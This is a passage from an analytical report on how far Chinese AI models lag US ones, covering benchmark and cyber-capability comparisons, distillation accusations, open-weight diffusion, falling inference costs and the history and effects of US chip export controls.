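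Kimi K3 was weakest on difficult mathematics and cybersecurity. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. The British government's AI Security Institute joined CAISI to test its hacking skills, and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models | GLM-5.2 |
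|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 | 28.5 | 11 |
| Full control of the target, out of 41 browser flaws | 0 | 20 on average | – |

Kimi K3 completed the network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven. The two institutes warn that their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 is unusually uncertain because it rests on one benchmark. They also scored GLM-5.2 at 24 per cent on ExploitBench, two weeks after CAISI alone had reported 21 per cent, so differences of a few points mean little.

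Kimi K3 narrowed the gap, though by less than the headlines suggested. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, estimated that it cut the gap to perhaps three to five months, from a debated six to nine. The estimate based on Epoch's index falls in the upper half of the three-to-five-month range.

### Why percentages and months do not compare

News reports often give the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, that the gap had fallen from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year to 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June. Bloomberg Intelligence also produced the 3 per cent estimate that circulated in October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, called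 that the lowest on record. But the same article quotes Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which had put the gap at 2.7 per cent as of March and called it "effectively closed".

Stanford's figure for March is lower than Bloomberg's for May, and CAISI measured a lag of eight months around the same time. These figures measure different things, so they do not contradict one another.

The percentage gap between two models' scores depends on where the scale starts. On Epoch's index, Kimi K3's 155.5 is 2.8 per cent below Fable 5's 160. If Epoch had subtracted 100 from every score, the gap would be 7.5 per cent, though the models would be the same. Percentage gaps also shrink as a test gets too easy. If the leader scores 99 per cent and the follower 97, the follower's score is 2 per cent lower, but it makes three times as many mistakes.

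Converting a percentage gap into months of lag also requires knowing how fast the leader's scores were rising. A fall from 6 to 3 per cent could mean that the lag had halved, or that American scores were near the top of the scale and had little room to rise.

The estimates in months are easier to compare, although they do not all measure the same thing either. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported a study published on 15 September 2026 by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's task-length data instead of using an index of test scores, and found open models 4.4 months behind closed ones. A study by the UK's AI Security Institute found that models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most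 of 2025, according to NDTV. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a range of three to twelve months in a report that Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) published in Chinese translation.

| Estimate | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to December 2025 | Chinese and US models | 7 on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | about 8 |
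| Epoch AI, May 2026 | open and closed models | 4 on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | about 6 |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | Chinese open-weight and closed models | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and US models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | open and closed models | 4.4 |

### What the figures leave out

Public tests mostly cover models that companies have released. Tang Jie, the chief scientist of Z.ai, has said that the gap "may in fact be widening" because American companies have many unreleased models, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. For example, Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before anyone outside the company did. scaling01 also thinks that American companies spend longer on safety testing, which might hide another month of their lead. Chinese companies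 presumably have unreleased models as well, but they have tended to publish their best work soon after finishing it.

The size of the lag also depends on the skill. Kimi K3 was at the frontier in building web pages but months behind in mathematics. Kyle Chan, writing for Brookings, sees a clear American lead of several months or more in most areas, including coding and long tasks for agents. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that Chinese models were roughly level in basic abilities and sometimes better in Chinese, but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use. An average over many skills can be misleading if one of them, such as hacking, matters much more than the others.

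Developers can also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, so that scores rise faster than ability. A fresh test of the same kind can help reveal this. *The best Chinese LLMs offer* compares scores on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination with scores on the 2025 paper. In one group's results, Chinese models dropped by 19.4 per cent and Western models by 15.6 per cent. In another group's, the drops were 11.2 and 10.8 per cent. The essay's own comparison shows a clearly larger drop for Chinese models, and it dismisses the other two as noisy because they include many weak models. Western companies evidently tune to benchmarks too. PortBench provides better evidence that tuning inflates the scores of Chinese models in particular, because GLM-5.2 was far behind American models there that it nearly matched on public coding tests.

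Cost favours China in some ways and the United States in others. Kimi K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, the word fragments by which developers charge for text, while Fable cost $50, according to Fortune (2026). But a model with cheaper tokens can still cost more to use, because some models need more tokens to finish the same task. CAISI compared the cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on tasks that both could solve. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more than GPT-5.4 mini's. A country with more and better chips can also run more copies of its model at higher speed, but no index of ability measures the number of copies.

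The measured lag also describes the past. It is the time since American models first had the capabilities that Chinese models have now. A government that wants to know how long it has to prepare needs to know when China will match today's American models. The two periods would be equal if both countries improved at the same steady rate, but they differ when the leader has just made a jump. In July 2026 Kimi K3 was about five months behind by the first measure, while Mythos Preview's head start was likely to last nine months or more.

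### The forecast for 2027, and a range

In November 2026, several reports predicted that the gap would grow. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the gap at up to nine months and attributed it to export controls, a chip industry that is still maturing and a crackdown on distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described Chinese developers as under pressure from both Washington and their American rivals.

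The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) has the most specific evidence, all from unnamed sources. Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. New limits on renting chips abroad could delay it into 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

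Slower releases widen the gap even if each new model launches as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose each new Moonshot model is five months behind the frontier at launch. With a release every six months, Moonshot would be 11 months behind just before each launch and eight on average. With a release every 12 months, it would be 17 months behind at worst and 11 on average. China as a whole would slip less, because Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai release models in between. Headlines on launch day tend to understate the gap because it is smallest then.

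The best current estimate is that released Chinese models are four to eight months behind released US models, and about six months is a reasonable single figure. Uncertainty in one model's score can shift this estimate by two or three months either way. The gap is probably shorter in routine coding, and longer in long software projects, difficult mathematics and the most advanced hacking. It is also longer if the comparison includes models that American companies have built but not released. The November forecast of nine months is plausible, but the new chip rule took effect only on 19 November, so no measurement yet includes its effects.

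scaling01 estimates that the length of task AI can handle doubles about every four months, faster than the seven months METR found in early 2025. On that pace a six-month lead means tasks nearly three times as long. That is a real advantage, but it is well short of the 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's favourable scenario. The record since 2023 supports the claim that the United States can stay in front. It does not show that the lead grows with time, since most measurements from 2026 are at or below the earlier average of seven months.

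## How frontier capabilities reach followers

Chinese developers have stayed about six months behind American ones, so they must learn of most American advances, or make them independently, within that time. Independent discovery happens because good researchers in different countries work on the same problems. Other advances spread through published research and the people who did it, open-weight models, distillation and falling prices. These channels overlap, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributes.

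### DeepSeek, January 2025

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. V3 was a pretrained model, which learns mostly by predicting text. R1 added a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises problems and the developer rewards good answers. DeepSeek reported in its paper that training V3 cost about $6 million, and commentators compared this with the billions that American companies were spending. If the comparison was fair, a Chinese company could match American models at a small fraction of the cost, and restricting its access to chips seemed pointless.

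Amodei pointed out that DeepSeek's $6 million covered the training of one model, but not the research behind it or the chips themselves. He cited unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, worth about $1 billion. If so, the $6 million was about 0.6 per cent of the hardware's cost. The American side of the comparison was also wrong, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

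Amodei then estimated what V3 should have cost. He thought the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 was weaker than the best American models by a factor of about two in training cost. On that basis, V3 should have cost about one-eighth as much as American models from a year earlier. If "a few tens of millions" means $30 million, V3 cost one-fifth as much as Sonnet, which fits the trend. Amodei had a commercial reason to play down a rival, but he was right to separate the cost of one training run from the cost of a research programme, and the same distinction applies to later claims about cheap Chinese models. He also called some of DeepSeek's engineering impressive, and noted that a Chinese company had never before been the first to show the expected fall in costs.

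American politicians became more interested in where DeepSeek's abilities had come from. In April 2025, the House Select Committee on China published the report *DeepSeek Unmasked*. A year later, The Next Web wrote that the US government was asking how much of its efficiency DeepSeek had earned and how much it had extracted from others.

### Papers and people

R1 is also the best evidence of how fast an idea can spread. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024 without showing users their full reasoning. Four months later, DeepSeek had a model of similar scale with similar results. Amodei argued that because reinforcement learning for reasoning was new, a small amount of spending brought large gains, and any company with a good pretrained model could get them. He expected this to stop as companies spent more.

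A follower also saves money by knowing that a method works, because it can skip many of the leader's failed experiments. DeepSeek published its own methods, so American companies could learn from it in the same way.

There is much less evidence about staff who change employers. Aschenbrenner's remark that a thief could pass on the recipe in an hour-long call is about what one person could reveal and doesn't show how often this happens. When Anthropic listed the ways Chinese companies keep up, it named their talent, their access to restricted chips and distillation, but not hiring from American companies. That omission is weak evidence that recruitment matters less, since a company would struggle to find out what a former employee had told a new employer.

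### Open-weight models

An open-weight release gives followers a whole model in one day. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. So within about a year, a capability that once needed a data centre can run on a home computer, where no government can easily control it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that the gap between open and closed models briefly closed in 2024 but reopened in 2025, so this channel does not get steadily stronger.

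Because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, this channel now carries capabilities mainly from China to everyone else, including criminals. In a joint report of 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China estimated that removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3 would take only a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. GLM-5.3 is a Z.ai model that came close to Mythos Preview at building working cyberattacks. The committees also cited public reports that an attacker used a Chinese-made tool running on a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions within days that autumn.

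There are signs that Chinese companies are becoming less willing to share their models. Anthropic wrote in May that they seemed to be keeping their best models to themselves. The two House committees say that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. The companies have a reason to restrict access, since they are losing a lot of money and cannot easily charge for weights that anyone can copy. But the change is far from complete, as Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 four months after Anthropic's remark.

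### Distillation

In distillation, a follower trains its model on a stronger model's answers, which include examples of how to break down a task, write code or use other software. The stronger model can also grade the weaker model's work. The follower does not get the stronger model's weights, so it still needs a good pretrained model and enough chips to train it. Its model mostly learns things the stronger model can already do, so distillation is better for catching up than for overtaking.

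Anthropic made the most detailed accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), alleging that three Chinese developers held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main skills sought |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding as an agent, use of tools |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning as an agent, coding, computer use, vision |
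| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers |

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The same month, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that it had evidence of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models", according to Defense One (2026). Google has also publicly condemned the practice. In November, Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) described increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output, based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents.

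There is good evidence that distillation happens, but its effect is harder to judge. DeepSeek, the company that caused the alarm, accounted for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges Anthropic counted. If each exchange had 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek collected about 300 million tokens, while developers pretrain large models on trillions. MiniMax collected by far the most, yet the Chinese models closest to the frontier in 2026 came from Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Anthropic's February post did not accuse Z.ai or Alibaba. But a small number of good examples can matter a great deal late in training, and Anthropic could count only what it detected on its own systems.

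The delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is more direct evidence that distillation matters, because better safeguards against it reportedly caused the delay. But that explanation comes from one unnamed source in The Business Times. Distillation probably saves Chinese developers some months and a good deal of money, but it probably doesn't explain most of their ability.

Washington responded in April 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the bill would require the government to assess such campaigns, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. The next day the White House science office issued a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mostly based in China, of distilling American models. The memorandum, a policy statement, told federal departments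 to share intelligence with American developers and help them strengthen their defences, but announced no sanctions.

A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai attributes the accusation to American unease about China's progress, especially its open models. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", since companies distil their own models to make smaller ones, but it has also asked Congress to clarify that distillation attacks are illegal. Distillation becomes an attack when it is done without the model owner's permission. A law against the technique would catch ordinary work by American developers, while a law against distilling without permission would use sanctions to enforce whatever terms of service a company wrote. A narrow rule against large-scale fraud would avoid most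 of these problems, though sanctions on Chinese developers could still affect the American companies that build on their models.

### Falling prices

Followers also benefit when last year's best performance becomes cheap. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. The cost fell fastest just after a model first reached a score, at 75-fold a year, and the rate had slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at five- to tenfold a year.

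The table shows what a follower would pay to run a job that cost $1 million when only a frontier model could do it. The middle column assumes that the rate of price decline slows evenly from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over two years.

| Wait | 13-fold a year | 75-fold, slowing to 4.7-fold | Fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $277,000 | $137,000 | $447,000 |
| 12 months | $77,000 | $27,000 | $200,000 |
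| 24 months | $5,900 | $2,800 | $40,000 |

A government or company that can wait a year therefore pays between 3 and 20 per cent of what the first users paid. The saving may be smaller than this suggests. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, suggested that prices fall partly because investors cover AI companies' losses. Another reader pointed out that the cost of finished work includes the cost of checking it, which probably falls more slowly.

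These costs are for using a model, and training one is a separate expense. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves sixfold a year. If so, matching a $100 million training run would cost about $17 million a year later and $3 million after two years. The follower would save this much only if it had the more efficient methods, so cheap training depends on those methods spreading. A follower that waited two years would also end up with a model that only matched one from two years earlier.

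American companies are also making AI cheaper. In an example from Roodman and Bye, OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 a question to score 75 per cent on a test of graduate-level science in January 2025, and less than 18 months later OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. In a blog post, *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Tabarrok (2026) concludes that open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, because those companies are also cutting the cost of each level of performance. Falling prices spread the use of AI to almost everyone, but they do not determine who supplies it.

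### American companies on Chinese models

Some of the best-known American companies rely partly on Chinese AI models. The two House committees studied the home-rental company Airbnb, the food-delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used Chinese models for customer service, coding and taking inventory. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. According to *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026), they handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families.

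Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything, so sales figures would miss this use. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, has said the company relies on Qwen because it is "fast and cheap". The chairmen of the two committees accept that companies choose these models for their ability, low cost and flexibility, and admit that American developers offer no open-weight alternative as good at the price. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who say that curbs would raise American companies' costs, a point that follows from the chairmen's own findings.

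The committees compare the situation to Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace. They add that models are harder to trace because companies adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. DoorDash estimated that replacing one embedded model could take six months.

The comparison is weaker on dependence. Alibaba cannot withdraw a model that Airbnb has already downloaded, so Beijing could cut off only later versions. A company left with an old model would probably want to replace it within a year or two anyway, because newer ones would do the same work at a much lower cost. Hidden faults in the models are a more serious worry, and the committees warn that ordinary tests may miss them.

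This trade makes it hard to treat the United States and China as two separate systems. If Anthropic's accusations are right, an American company that downloads a Moonshot or MiniMax model gets some of what those companies learned from Claude. It then runs the model in the United States, often on American chips, to make its business more productive. If Ding is right that a country gains power by adopting a technology widely, free Chinese models could strengthen the United States. The committees would reply that these models also give Chinese developers influence over American products. Both effects are real, and nobody has measured which is larger.

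### Which capabilities stay exclusive

The first premise was that a country can gain a lead and keep it. So far that has held for the frontier as a whole, but not for many individual capabilities. Followers have almost caught up in ordinary conversation. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model had a rating of 1,503 on Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, and Alibaba's had 1,449. People would prefer Anthropic's answer about 58 per cent of the time under the chess formula that inspired the ratings. Skill in school mathematics and routine coding has also reached followers within months.

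Keeping a model off the market slows the spread of its capabilities only a little. Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, so rivals had few chances to distil it, yet GLM-5.3 nearly matched its rate of building complete attacks about five months later. Other strong American models were on sale by then and may have helped. Followers have taken longer on very hard mathematics and long software projects, probably because these need more compute and because models learn less from the answers alone.

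Chips do not spread in any of these ways. A follower with equally good methods but a seventh of the chips can run fewer copies of its model and fewer experiments. Whether governments can keep it short of chips depends on how well export controls work.

If progress speeds up, a constant lag in time becomes a larger gap in capability. According to Epoch AI, the top score on its index rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models and by 14 points a year afterwards. A seven-month lag therefore equaled 3.5 points at the old speed and equals about 8 now. The leader has a larger advantage but no more time to use it. Defenders still have about six months to repair their software before anyone can get a similar model to attack it with, and an army that needs 12 months to certify a model would not be ready before the lead ran out.

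The lag would matter much more if automated research made progress ten times faster, as Aschenbrenner expected. A six-month lead would then equal 70 points, compared with the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A follower could keep the lag at six months only by speeding up its own research just as much, which would require its own automated researchers and probably a great many chips.

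## Export controls as a test

Export controls are the most direct attempt to make the American lead last, because followers can copy a method within months but cannot copy a chip factory. The controls have been in place for four years, but their effect is hard to judge because nobody can observe how China would have fared if it had kept buying Nvidia's best chips after 2022.

Comparing the American lead before and after the controls is a poor test of their effect, because too much else changed. Some experts put the lead at three years or more in late 2022, when the controls began, and it has averaged about seven months since 2023. Taken alone, that drop would suggest that the controls helped China, but the lead would probably have shrunk anyway. ChatGPT came out weeks after the first rules, Chinese companies then invested heavily in language models, and American companies released open-weight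 models that anyone could build on. Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, asked in his Senate subcommittee testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, where the United States would be without the controls. That is the right question, but only indirect evidence can answer it.

### The rules since 2022

Before the broader rules began in October 2022, the first Trump administration had pressed the Netherlands to stop the Dutch company ASML from selling China its extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits on chips. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 Cairo Review essay by the technology analyst Paul Triolo, describes the early rules, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) covers the latest.

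| Date | Decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | first package | restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips, chipmaking tools and parts for supercomputers |
| October 2023 | update | changes the performance limits and adds more technologies |
| December 2024 | third package | adds more chipmaking tools and blacklists many more Chinese chip companies |
| January 2025 | "diffusion" rule | sets up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controls some model weights |
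| April 2025 | H20 ban | stops sales of a chip Nvidia had designed for China |
| May 2025 | diffusion rule dropped | the Commerce Department says it will not enforce the rule |
| July 2025 | H20 reversal | lets Nvidia sell the H20 to China again |
| December 2025 | H200 decision | lets Nvidia sell China a much more powerful chip |
| November 2026 | remote-access rule | restricts chips for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies |

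US rules on chip sales to China have never stayed the same for long. In 2025 alone, Washington banned the H20, allowed it again and then allowed the H200, while Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation of chips, stayed off limits. The H20 is mainly useful for inference, or running a trained model. On 2 December 2025, days before the administration agreed to H200 sales, Chhabra warned senators against them. Supporters argue that such sales keep China dependent on American technology. Chhabra answered that China would buy American chips only until it could replace them.

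The diffusion rule failed for a different reason. It would have sorted countries into tiers, and American companies protested, as did allied governments outside the top tier. Commerce did not formally remove most of the rule until November 2026, so for 18 months companies were unsure which parts still applied.

In June 2026 the government tried to control the models themselves. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, describes a 12 June letter ordering Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The administration lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after the company agreed to extra safeguards. The article concludes that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar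 capabilities were available elsewhere.

Chips are easier to control than access to a model because somebody has to ship them to an address. But a company in Beijing can use a chip in Malaysia over the internet. As Anthropic explained in May 2026, American export law covered the sale of chips but not this remote access. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) presents the November rule as a way to prevent it.

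Under the rule, anyone exporting advanced chips to any country now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China, or with a parent company there. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores roughly 15,800, so the limit is about 760 of them, counted across any data centres that work as one. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is an American company.

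Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". They already have their current chips, so the main threat is that they will not get the next generation. On 3 December, according to The Washington Sun, members of Congress were considering stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill and seeking Trump's approval.

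### What fewer chips should do

A company with fewer chips takes longer to train a model of a given size, runs fewer experiments to improve the next one and can serve fewer customers. Controls on chipmaking tools are meant to stop China from making up the shortage with its own chips.

A formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives a rough idea of the effect on research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses it to study a single company:

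software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

The same formula can compare two countries. Suppose they have equally good researchers and neither can use the other's ideas. If one has *r* times the compute, it makes progress *r*^0.45 times as fast, and the other falls behind by 12 × (1 − 1/*r*^0.45) months each year. If AI systems did all the research, the labour would need chips too. The exponents on labour and compute would then add up to 1, and the other country would fall behind by 12 × (1 − 1/*r*) months each year.

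| Leader's compute advantage | Months the follower loses each year, people doing the research | Months lost each year, AI doing the research |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.2 | 6 |
| 4 times | 5.6 | 9 |
| 7 times | 7.0 | 10.3 |
| 11 times | 7.9 | 10.9 |

Kahl's figures for each country's share of the world's AI compute imply that the US has about seven times as much as China. Anthropic cites a study that estimates the advantage would be roughly 11 times if Washington tightened export controls. According to the formula, a sevenfold advantage since the start of 2023 should have added more than two years to the gap by now. The gap has stayed at around seven months, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong.

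Chinese companies clearly do not come up with every idea themselves. National shares of compute may also be misleading, because Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. A Chinese developer that gets a large part of its country's chips could be much closer to an American rival in compute than a factor of seven suggests. The ratio was probably also smaller in earlier years, and Chinese companies have used chips that official sales figures leave out.

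The table also shows that each further cut in China's chips matters less. Raising the compute advantage from two to four times sets the follower back an extra 2.4 months a year, while raising it from seven to 11 times sets it back less than one. If Chinese companies have a seventh as much compute as American ones, stopping American methods from leaking would widen the lead more than another round of chip rules. If smuggling and renting chips have brought the actual advantage down to two or three times, enforcing the existing rules could still make a large difference.

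### Evidence that the shortage is real

Anthropic's main figures come from an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's production plans. It forecasts that Huawei's total output, measured in processing performance, will be 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The fall does not mean that Huawei will make fewer chips. If Nvidia doubled its output in 2027, the percentage would halve even if Huawei's output stayed the same. Google and Amazon also make AI chips, so Nvidia's output understates the American total.

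Chhabra gave senators larger estimates in 2025. He said that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that the United States was probably ahead in quantity by a factor of 100. Together these imply a 400-fold lead, whereas a 4 per cent share implies a 25-fold lead. The estimates cover different years and may count different chips, but the size of the disagreement is a reason not to rely on any one of them. Even if the lead is only 25-fold, China cannot replace American chips from its own factories in the next year or two. It lacks extreme ultraviolet machines and struggles to mass-produce high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

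Chinese executives also say that they are short of chips. Anthropic quotes one at a large cloud company who called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge". Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that China had to "face up to the gap" in core technologies. Executives have reasons to complain, since they want more chips and a shortage gives them an excuse for coming second. But Anthropic notes that Chinese claims that the controls are futile come mostly from officials and state media, who want Washington to abandon the controls.

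Companies' actions are better evidence than their statements. In July 2026, Moonshot was looking for more Blackwell chips to train Kimi K4, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026). If Huawei's chips were good enough, Moonshot would have little reason to seek chips it cannot legally buy.

Moonshot is also the clearest case of the controls slowing a developer down, since it expects the time between its major releases to double if it loses its overseas computing power. Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*, adds that the company rents the computing power it trains on, prefers overseas providers, and might not release Kimi K4 until the middle of 2027.

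This is only what unnamed sources said Moonshot expected, a week after the rule took effect. Kimi K4 is also much larger than Kimi K3, so it would probably have taken longer to train anyway. Still, the controls were supposed to produce this link between chips and release dates, and the account of it comes from inside a company that would rather not publicize it.

### Evidence that the controls leak

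The obvious evidence against the controls is that Chinese models have stayed close to the frontier. Critics made this point about DeepSeek in January 2025, and could make it again about Kimi K3, which was about five months behind in July 2026. Either chips matter less than supporters of the controls assume, or Chinese companies got the chips anyway, and these two explanations have opposite implications for policy.

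The White House believes the second explanation. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of buying servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, and of using others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He also accused it of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, and Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House's account (Stan, 2026, The Next Web). If Kratsios is right, Kimi K3 is little evidence of what a Chinese company could do under controls that worked.

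Other large Chinese developers seem to have done the same. Anthropic cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips, and a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models in South-East Asian data centres. Training abroad was open to them because American law did not cover remote access.

In the largest smuggling case, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. If each chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, that is about 60,000 chips. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's computing power at the equivalent of about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the chips in this case would amount to about 4 per cent of OpenAI's total. Smuggling on that scale is enough to train a very good model, but far from enough to run as many experiments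 or serve as many customers as OpenAI does.

Supporters of the controls are partly right that leaks call for better enforcement, and Washington could have closed the remote-access gap years earlier. But Chinese companies have moved from buying weaker chips designed for them, to smuggling chips, to renting computing capacity abroad, and they will probably look for another route now. Rented capacity is especially hard to police because a customer can work through a subsidiary or split its work among unconnected data centres that each stay below the limit.

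Another objection is that the controls push China to learn to do without American chips. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use scarce chips more efficiently. Triolo writes that even Eric Schmidt now basically admits the controls have accelerated China's advances. Anthropic replies that Beijing started its big chip programmes, including Made in China 2025, years before the controls, and that Chinese companies still cannot make enough good chips.

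Anthropic's reply shows that Beijing wanted its own chip industry in any case. But the controls also did something subsidies could not, by giving Huawei a large group of Chinese customers who cannot get Nvidia's best products. How much this matters depends on how quickly Huawei can turn their money into better chips. Judging by the production figures for 2026 and 2027, it is not doing so quickly.

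### Triolo's case

Besides the leaks, Triolo criticizes how American officials adopted the controls. He traces them to "compute governance", the idea that governments can manage dangerous AI by restricting the hardware. Its original purpose was to stop anyone from misusing advanced AI, and he thinks officials then applied it to China without considering the effects on chip companies, supply chains or relations with Beijing. He says the controls have cost companies such as Nvidia, Intel and ASML hundreds of billions of dollars and reduced the money they have for research. China retaliated with its own limits on critical minerals and rare earths.

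He gives no calculation to support his estimate of the cost, and Nvidia still has plenty of customers. Some of his other claims also look weaker now. He wrote in 2025 that both countries had enough compute for at least two more generations of models, but by late 2026 Moonshot and Z.ai were facing delays. He also says that China's leading AI companies have little or no connection to its military. The military's reported purchases of DeepSeek's models suggest some connection, though they don't make DeepSeek part of the military.

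Triolo is more persuasive about safety and war. He argues that no set of international safety rules can work without China, and that the controls make Chinese participation less likely. He also fears that if Beijing thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, it might act against Taiwan, where TSMC makes their chips. The controls could increase that risk in a way he does not spell out. If China buys chips from Taiwan, a war would cut off its own supply, so blocking those purchases removes one of its reasons to avoid war.

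### If algorithms matter most

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published a finding that seems to weaken its own case for export controls. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In May the company had argued for tighter controls partly on the ground that most gains had "historically" come from using more compute. Both statements may be true of different periods, but the recent period matters more for whether the controls work now.

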